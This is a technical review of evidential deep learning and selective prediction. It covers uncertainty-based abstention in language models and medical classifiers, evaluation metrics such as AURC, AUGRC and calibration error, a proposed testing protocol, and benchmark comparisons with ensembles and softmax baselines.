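### Evidential methods for language models

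EDL needs a fixed list of classes, and free text doesn't have one, so researchers have fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions and treated the answer letters as classes. But the letter A stands for a different answer in every question, so evidence for A does not accumulate for one stable category, as evidence for "cat" can in an image classifier.

In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) re-examined IB-EDL, a 2025 method that discourages the network from producing more evidence than it needs. McNamara trained Llama-3-8B on four-option science questions, then tested whether vacuity could identify questions from other collections. The original code set the number of options to five for two of these collections, although 99.5% of their questions had four. The table gives that code's detection scores with the wrong and right number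 of options.

| Unfamiliar questions | EDL, five options | EDL, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| Harder science | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

Counting an extra option only for the unfamiliar questions makes them look more uncertain. In McNamara's own version of the code, changing only the 4 to a 5 in the vacuity formula raised EDL's score on the easy science questions from 0.494 to 0.840. The same setting appears in earlier and later projects.

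The corrected scores for vacuity are poor at detecting a different set of science questions. This is not necessarily a failure, because a model trained on one set may be able to answer another, in which case it should answer rather than abstain. Testing whether vacuity is useful for abstention would require comparing it with the model's errors. The much higher scores on mathematics suggest that vacuity responds to a large change of subject.

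Other recent methods convert a trained model, as in *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), or distill uncertainty into a more efficient model, as in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025). McNamara raises a related concern about the distillation paper. It trained a model on a two-class task and tested it on a ten-class task, and its entropy-based scores also depend on the number of classes.

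*EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies the mathematics of EDL to a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. A smaller model reads each of five passages and assigns evidence to the possible answers. This smaller model is prompted and has no evidential training, so the criticisms of EDL's loss do not apply, but nothing ensures that the evidence it assigns behaves like counts. The system combines the evidence from the passages, then answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is above 0.65.

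Dempster's rule can give a low vacuity even when passages conflict, and the rule Hossain and colleagues use to combine passages avoids this. Suppose two passages support different answers, each with a belief of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.2. As with the two drone sensors, Dempster's rule gives a combined vacuity of 0.11, so the system would answer directly. Hossain and colleagues add 60% of the conflicting belief to the uncertainty. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the shared vacuity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the combined uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42, and the system explains the disagreement.

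However, the result depends on the order in which the passages are combined. If a third passage agrees with the first, combining the three in that order gives an uncertainty of 0.22, and the system answers directly. Combining the same three with the dissenting passage last gives an uncertainty of 0.47, and the system reports a disagreement.

On questions with unreliable or contradictory sources, 34.8% of the system's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for the best alternative. The system also abstained on more of these questions (39.2% compared with 25.1%). If abstentions contained no such claims, the rates among the remaining responses were 57% and 60%, so most of the improvement could come from answering less. Hossain and colleagues dispute this, citing a rise in a separate measure of factual accuracy from 38.5 to 47.1. On ordinary questions that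 required combining several facts, the system abstained less often than the same alternative (5.2% compared with 12.5%), with similar accuracy.

Raising both thresholds by 0.15 cut abstentions on the difficult questions to 28.4%, and the share of responses with unsupported claims also fell, to 32.1%. This result is harder to explain, because answering more questions should have added errors if the uncertainty score ranked them well.

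Abstention can help language models even without a Dirichlet distribution. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into conditions and use a separate model to check each one against the evidence. Across six language models, withholding low-confidence answers reduced errors substantially, while the choice of model affected accuracy only modestly. They assign a greater loss to wrongly supporting a claim than to wrongly rejecting it, and zero loss to abstaining. Taken literally, these losses would make never answering the best policy, so a useful system needs either a positive loss for abstaining or a minimum coverage.

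### The people who receive the cases

Accuracy after referral usually covers only the cases the classifier did not refer. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical applications, objects that reporting this figure alone leaves out the burden on clinicians. In the skin-lesion simulation, for example, the classifier gets 76 of 1,000 lesions wrong. If it refers 200, it makes about 14 errors on the other 800, so the referred group contains about 62 lesions that it would have misclassified and 138 that it would have classified correctly.

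A dermatologist who is right about 90% of the 200 referred lesions would make 20 errors, for a total of 34 instead of the 76 made without referrals. At 69%, the total would still be 76, despite the extra readings. The simulation's accuracy would be 98.2% in either case because it excludes referred lesions.

There is some evidence that people also struggle with cases where a classifier is uncertain. Ghesu and colleagues asked four radiologists to agree on new labels for 689 chest X-rays. The average vacuity was 0.41 for images whose labels the panel changed and 0.16 for the rest. Some of the original labels were wrong because software had misread a radiologist's report, but others were for images that were poor or showed very subtle signs of disease. A single reader may repeat the original mistake on such an image. A panel or a different test could be a better fallback, though a more expensive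 one.

When staff time is limited, a system should refer the cases where a person would most reduce the chance of an error. Suppose a radiologist has time for one more scan. On the first scan, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the radiologist 60%. On the second, the figures are 75% and 95%. Referring the second scan reduces the chance of an error by 20 points, compared with 5 for the first, so the second is the better choice even though the model is much less certain about the first. Ranking cases by vacuity or entropy would refer the first scan instead.

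*Knowing When to Quit* warns that users may come to assume that a system always abstains when it is unsure, and so rely too heavily on the answers it does give. It also warns that some groups could get worse service if the system abstains more often on their questions. Both concerns are plausible, but the paper's experiments involved no users and so measured neither effect.

A deferral rule can change how well experts perform. Training data usually comes from decisions they made on their normal mix of work. Once the system handles the easy cases, the experts see mostly difficult ones, perhaps with less time for each, and their past accuracy may no longer be a good estimate of $q(x)$. An operator therefore needs to keep checking a sample of the experts' decisions on deferred cases and update the rule when their accuracy changes.

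## How to test a classifier that can abstain

A classifier can lower its error rate by answering less often, so the rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of inputs answered. The risk–coverage curve shows both. To draw it, a tester sorts the predictions on a labeled test set by confidence and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. Each step adds a point showing the coverage and selective risk for the predictions accepted so far.

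Suppose a classifier makes five predictions, and its third and fifth most confident ones are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.197 | 0.16 |

The average selective risk, 0.197, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better. It depends on how many errors the classifier makes and where they fall in the order. The best order for this classifier puts both errors last, which would give an AURC of 0.13. The difference of 0.067 is the excess AURC. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) also uses a normalized version, which divides the excess by the gap between the overall error rate and the best AURC. Here that is 0.067/0.27, or 0.25. A perfect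 order scores 0 and a random one scores about 1.

The best order, which ranks every correct prediction above every error, can be impossible to achieve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the highest possible accuracy at coverage $c$ as 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy without abstention. By this bound, a classifier that is 90% accurate without abstention could be perfect up to 90% coverage. But if every input has the same 10% chance of an unpredictable outcome, no confidence score can raise accuracy above 90% at any coverage. An excess AURC above zero therefore does not prove that a better score exists.

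### Why very confident errors can dominate

Generalized risk is the number of errors divided by the number of all inputs, including those the classifier has not answered. This is the quantity that conformal risk control limits. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging it over all coverages. The average is called the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), and it is 0.16 in the example.

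They accept that selective risk is the right number for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. Their objection is to averaging it over thresholds. Among $n$ predictions, an error in position $i$ adds the following amounts to the two areas:

$$\text{AURC:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}, \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-i+1}{n}.$$

With 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in 5,000th place, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. A classifier can therefore be more accurate, rank its errors better and still have a worse AURC. Here is an example with 20 predictions:

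| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 20 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Chance that a correct answer outranks an error | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.053 | 0.083 |

Traub and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on CIFAR-10 when they compared the abstention score from Deep Gamblers with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC because it was very confident in a few of its 446 errors. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images, so the AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

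For a large test set, the AUGRC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error. The first part comes from imperfect ranking, and the second would remain even with a perfect one. The whole has a simple meaning. If a tester sets the threshold at the confidence of one randomly drawn input and then draws another, the AUGRC is the probability that the classifier answers the second input and gets it wrong.

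The choice of measure changed many of the rankings in Traub and colleagues' tests. They compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), however, compared two methods for models that link images and text and reached the same conclusions with both measures. The choice probably matters most when the methods perform similarly.

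The AURC's emphasis on errors among the most confident predictions makes some sense if a system will answer only its most confident tenth of inputs, since only the errors on those inputs matter. But in that case, reporting the selective risk at 10% coverage is simpler.

### What the other measures leave out

Accuracy at a fixed coverage is the easiest result to explain. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives accuracy on the most confident 10%, 25% and 50% of a model's answers. This measure suits an operator who knows how many cases the staff can review. But it doesn't measure accuracy at other coverages, and methods may rank differently at 50% and 90%. Low coverages also leave little data. At 10% coverage, a test set of 1,000 examples leaves 100 answers, so one error changes accuracy by one percentage point.

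The AUROC for error detection measures ranking alone, so it can improve while a classifier gets much worse. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* includes a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Its results on clean and attacked images were:

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 51.6% |
| AUROC for errors | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| AURC | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| AUGRC | 2.8 | 12.3 |

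The last three rows are on a scale up to 100. The AUGRC more than quadrupled under the attack, although the attack seems to have helped if judged by the AUROC. The formula above shows why the AUGRC rose so much. With so many errors, even a perfect ranking would leave it at 11.7.

The same statistic can measure whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, but it doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a threshold catches 95% of them while also flagging 5% of the familiar ones. The system raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) notes that the best detector of unfamiliar inputs is also not necessarily the best measure of the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

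A more direct test of epistemic uncertainty is to add training data. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers train a model on larger and larger subsets of CIFAR-10 and measure its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed set of test images. The uncertainty of the paper's own model, MoDEX, fell as the subsets grew, but that of the evidential methods Shen and colleagues tested stayed almost constant.

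This test is necessary but rather easy to pass. The average entropy of an ordinary softmax network would probably fall too, because more training data usually makes a network more accurate and more confident. Any fall in the score also counts as a pass, even a fall of only 5% with 100 times as much data. A more informative test would be to add examples of one class and check whether uncertainty falls mainly for that class.

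A tester can also check whether a model's two uncertainty scores measure different things. The epistemic score should respond to unfamiliar inputs and the aleatoric score to ambiguous ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found no method, evidential or otherwise, whose scores behaved this way in practice.

When several people have labeled each input, their label frequencies approximate the true class probabilities, so a tester can check whether the model's range of predictions contains them. Hofman and colleagues ran this check on ensembles. On microscope images of mouse bone with about 15 labels each, the range of ten networks' predictions contained the label frequencies for only 3% of images. Some of the misses occurred because 15 labels give only rough frequencies, but a figure this low suggests that the networks agreed far too closely. The same check would be worth running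 on an evidential network's Dirichlet distribution.

Average misclassification cost comes closest to what an operator cares about, but a tester should also report the average cost of the best constant label, meaning the same label for every input, at the prevalence expected in use. Suppose 1% of scans show cancer, a missed cancer has a cost of 20 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. A classifier that finds 90% of cancers and raises false alarms on 20% of healthy scans has an average cost of 0.02 + 0.198, or about 0.22, which is worse than the 0.20 from labeling every scan "harmless". At a prevalence of 2%, the classifier is better, with an average cost of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the constant label.

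Expected calibration error groups the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is their total number. A low value means that confidence matches accuracy on average. It does not mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a classifier is 80% accurate and has a confidence of 0.8 on every input, its calibration error is zero and its confidence is useless for choosing when to abstain. The AURC has the opposite gap, because squaring every confidence would ruin the calibration and leave the order unchanged. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), studies usually report one of the two and omit the other.

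### A failed network with excellent calibration

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki observed an extreme case of this in their 2026 study of ensembles and evidential networks. They trained two evidential classifiers on CIFAR-100 that differed only in whether the weight of the KL term rose gradually. The one with the gradual schedule learned normally, while the other collapsed to 1% accuracy, which is chance for 100 classes. The collapsed network nevertheless had the lower calibration error, 0.0025 compared with 0.075.

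The low error is easy to explain. The collapsed network gave every class a probability of about 0.01 and was right about 1% of the time, so its confidence was almost exactly correct. Its total concentration had meanwhile grown to about 10 million, which gives a vacuity of 0.00001. A tester who looked only at calibration and vacuity would have seen a well-calibrated network with overwhelming evidence. (The growth itself is surprising, since a KL term at full strength should penalize it.)

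They therefore recommend two plots. A reliability diagram shows accuracy at each level of confidence, and a pair of histograms shows the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions separately. Either plot would have made the network's collapse obvious, because all its predictions would have the same very low confidence. Its accuracy would also have revealed the collapse, which is a good reason never to report calibration error alone.

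### Fifty networks with different coverage

In the same study, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki measured how much abstention depends on the random seed by training 50 ordinary networks on a set of medical images, changing only the seed. At a target error rate of 10%, coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%, so a hospital using one of these networks might refer between 31% and 44% of its cases, depending on the seed. The researchers ranked predictions by the variance of a Dirichlet fitted to each network's outputs, but a single network gives only one probability vector per image, so it is unclear how they obtained a variance.

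Averaging over networks should reduce this variation. For each image, they collected the probability vectors of up to 50 networks and estimated a total concentration from each class's mean and variance, as Hoblos and colleagues did for the top class alone. They averaged these estimates over the classes and multiplied the result by each class's mean to get the Dirichlet's parameters. Refining the parameters by maximum likelihood raised accuracy slightly for ensembles of five or ten networks, but it made no difference to the accuracy of larger ones and usually worsened the probabilities assigned to the correct classes.

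The plain average over classes can make the networks appear to agree much more closely than they do, because a class that hardly matters can dominate it. Suppose three classes have means of 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001. The first two classes each imply a total of about 15, but the third implies 998, which raises the average to about 343.

They then compared an ensemble of 50 with two evidential networks on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven classes. One evidential network used the digamma loss, and the other used squared error with an exponential activation. All three classifiers abstained when the total variance of the Dirichlet exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set on separate calibration images to give an error rate of about 10%. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies on 1,002 test images.

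| | EDL, digamma | EDL, exponential | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 63% | 56% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| F1 score on answered images | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Log loss on answered images | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Errors among answered images | 55 of 634 | 48 of 559 | 71 of 701 |
| Errors among rejected images | 185 of 368 | 201 of 443 | 132 of 301 |

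The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms and here gives every class equal weight. Log loss is the average of $-\log p_y$ and is large when a network is confidently wrong. The ensemble was best on both, and it also answered 7 to 14 percentage points more of the images.

The ensemble's lead in coverage is less clear than it looks because the methods were compared at different error rates. The evidential networks' error rates on the test images were 8.7% and 8.6%, below the 10% target, while the ensemble's was 10.1%. With thresholds that met the target exactly, both evidential networks would have classified more images. The rejected images also do not support Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's claim that the ensemble's variance separates errors from correct answers more clearly. Half of the images that the digamma network rejected were errors, compared with 44% for the ensemble.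 Much of the ensemble's advantage probably comes from making fewer errors before any images were rejected (203, against 240 and 249 for the evidential networks).

The best choice also depends on the penalty for a referral. If an error has a penalty of 1 and a referral 0.05, the totals are 73 for the digamma network, 70 for the exponential one and 86 for the ensemble. If the referral penalty is 0.3, the totals are 165, 181 and 161. In practice, an operator would set a new threshold for each penalty, which could change the order again.

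The comparison does not isolate the effect of evidential training either. The ensemble needed 50 networks for every prediction and about 33 times as much training as one evidential network. If the earlier test with 50 seeds used the same skin images, the coverages of both evidential networks fall within or at the edge of the range for single ordinary networks. A fairer test would have included one softmax network, with its own threshold, and several runs of each evidential network.

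### A test protocol

Each step below prevents a particular mistake in judging such a system.

1. **Use separate data for training, tuning, calibration and testing.** Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki split their images 60/20/10/10. The tuning set is for choosing the loss and its settings, the calibration set is for the threshold, and the test set is for one final measurement. A threshold chosen on the test data, as in the speech-command experiments, makes the results look too good. All images of one patient should go into the same set, or the network may recognize the patient instead of the disease.

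2. **Train every method with several seeds.** This keeps a lucky run from passing as a better method. The tester should draw a separate curve for each network, because their uncertainty scores may be on different scales. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) follows this rule by computing the AURC and AUGRC within each held-out part of the data.

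3. **Include a softmax network and an ensemble.** Both need the same architecture and the same effort in tuning, and the softmax network needs an abstention threshold. Otherwise a study can credit the Dirichlet with gains that any threshold would bring. A comparison among evidential methods alone can also hide a poor classifier, such as the ReLU version that did so badly on CIFAR-100 in the tests by Pandey and colleagues.

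4. **Test on near and far unfamiliar inputs.** A network trained on animals may easily reject pictures of fabric and still accept an animal it has never seen. Testers also need to check that the "unfamiliar" images really are unfamiliar. The creators of NINCO, a set of 5,879 such images for ImageNet classifiers, inspected every one because older sets contained objects from ImageNet's own classes.

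5. **Test on shifted data from more than one source.** A method that works at one outside hospital may fail at the next. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tested a correction for changes in how common each eye disease is. On one outside collection of photographs, the correction lowered the excess AURC of every system. On another, it raised the excess AURC of six of the eight systems when the test covered only the diseases shared with the training data.

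6. **Report errors and coverage for each class and patient group.** Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 16 wrong, a selective risk of 2%. If 40 of the answered scans show cancer and 12 of the errors are missed cancers, the system misses 30% of the cancers it rules on. The F1 score of 0.43 for the digamma network, despite 91% accuracy on its answers, points to a problem of this kind with the rarer skin conditions.

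7. **Use realistic costs for errors and referrals.** Counting a referred case as correct, or leaving it out, makes a system that refers everything look perfect. The thyroid study sends deferred images to a separate radiologist-review group and does not count them as diagnosed. A full test would add the reviewers' errors and time.

Every test result has sampling error. If a system makes 50 errors on its answers, that count has a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone, so a difference between 48 and 55 errors does not show that one method is better. Resampling the test set, as Traub and colleagues did, gives a range for each result and for the difference between two methods.

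### How evidential methods rank in benchmarks

Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares evidential methods with a wide range of alternatives, with three runs per method. The table shows a selection of the results. The selective prediction column gives the average accuracy over all rejection rates, which equals 1 minus the AURC. The other columns give AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images.

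| Method | ImageNet: selective | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: selective | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
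| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| NatPN | – | – | – | 0.888 | 0.256 | 0.220 |

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) trains a softmax network with constraints and then fits a density model to its features. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but records the lowest and highest probability they predict for each class.

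EDL scored lower than the single softmax network in every column, and so did PostNet and NatPN wherever Hofman and colleagues tested them. On ImageNet, EDL ranked 18th of 24 entries for selective prediction and PostNet ranked 23rd. The ImageNet gaps are many times larger than the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 gaps are less certain, since EDL's score for far images varied by about 0.02 between runs, which is about the size of its gap to the softmax network.

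These results are strong evidence against choosing a standard evidential classifier by default, but they do not show why it does worse. The selective-prediction score combines accuracy with ranking, so EDL could score lower because it classifies less accurately, because its uncertainty ranks errors less well, or both. Hofman and colleagues tested only one form of EDL, with squared error, a KL term and vacuity as the epistemic score. Chen and colleagues improved detection on CIFAR-10 by dropping the KL term, so a better-tuned version might close some of the gap there.

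In the temperature-scaling row, the selective score on ImageNet fell from 0.927 to 0.914, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that order-preserving recalibration does little for abstention. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by top probability. Suppose one image has logits of 3 and 2 and eight very low ones, while another has a logit of 3 and nine zeros. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69. Doubling every logit changes these to 0.88 and 0.98, so the second image now ranks higher. An operator should therefore redraw the risk–coverage curve after recalibrating.

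Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the examples people label next. If a score measures reducible uncertainty, selecting the most uncertain examples should help the model learn faster. The CIFAR-10 models started with 1,000 labeled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Average accuracy over the rounds was 79.4% for an ordinary network with randomly selected images, 81.5% when it selected images whose two most likely classes had similar predicted probabilities, and 84.3% for an ensemble. PostNet reached about 80% and EDL 62.2%.

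On a set of handwritten letters described by numerical features, EDL averaged 17.7%, while the ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. Poor choices of examples are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The evidential network probably failed to learn from the small training sets, as it did in other few-shot tests, so this result is little evidence of whether vacuity is a good way to choose examples. For the other methods, total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, so active learning is a weaker test of epistemic uncertainty than one would expect from its rationale.

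Computation is still a reason to avoid ensembles. In this benchmark, ensemble-based methods took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, and single networks took about 3. EDL saves that time, but so does DDU, which also predicts with one network in one pass. DDU beat EDL in five of the six columns, losing only on near unfamiliar images for ImageNet.
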